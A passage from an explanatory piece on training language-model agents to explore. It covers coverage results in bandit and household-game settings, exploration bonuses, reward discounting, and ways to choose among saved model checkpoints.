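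Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% without any of this training. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose by 8.6 points when it read Claude's notes. The way companies now train their models therefore doesn't generally cause poor coverage.

### Rewards that pay for information

Training on ordinary rewards raised coverage in Schmied and colleagues' bandits and lowered it in Ye and colleagues' games. A likely reason is that every training run in the bandits had a different best arm, so the model had to find it each time. A household game is more predictable. If mugs are usually on the counter, a model gets more reward by learning that than by learning to search, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two until someone moves the mugs. Varying the layout during training should encourage searching, even without a separate reward for it.

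Bonuses for trying new arms or visiting new places address the problem directly, but each one stops after the first visit, so an agent could collect them all and then follow the greedy strategy. A coverage reward also requires a list of everything there is to find, which a simulator can provide but most real settings don't have.

With the payoff and regret-based rewards, Chen and colleagues discounted each later round by 5%, so a reward 45 rounds away counted for about a tenth as much as an immediate one. Longer runs and less discounting would make exploration more valuable to the model, but they would also make it harder to identify which choice led to a reward during training.

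A better way of choosing among saved versions of a model could help without any change to the reward. Chen and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the lowest cumulative regret, a rule that can favour the hasty agent in the example. They could instead have kept the version with the fewest suffix failures or the lowest regret in its worst tenth of runs. The worst tenth of 64 runs is only about six, so the second measure would need more runs than they used.
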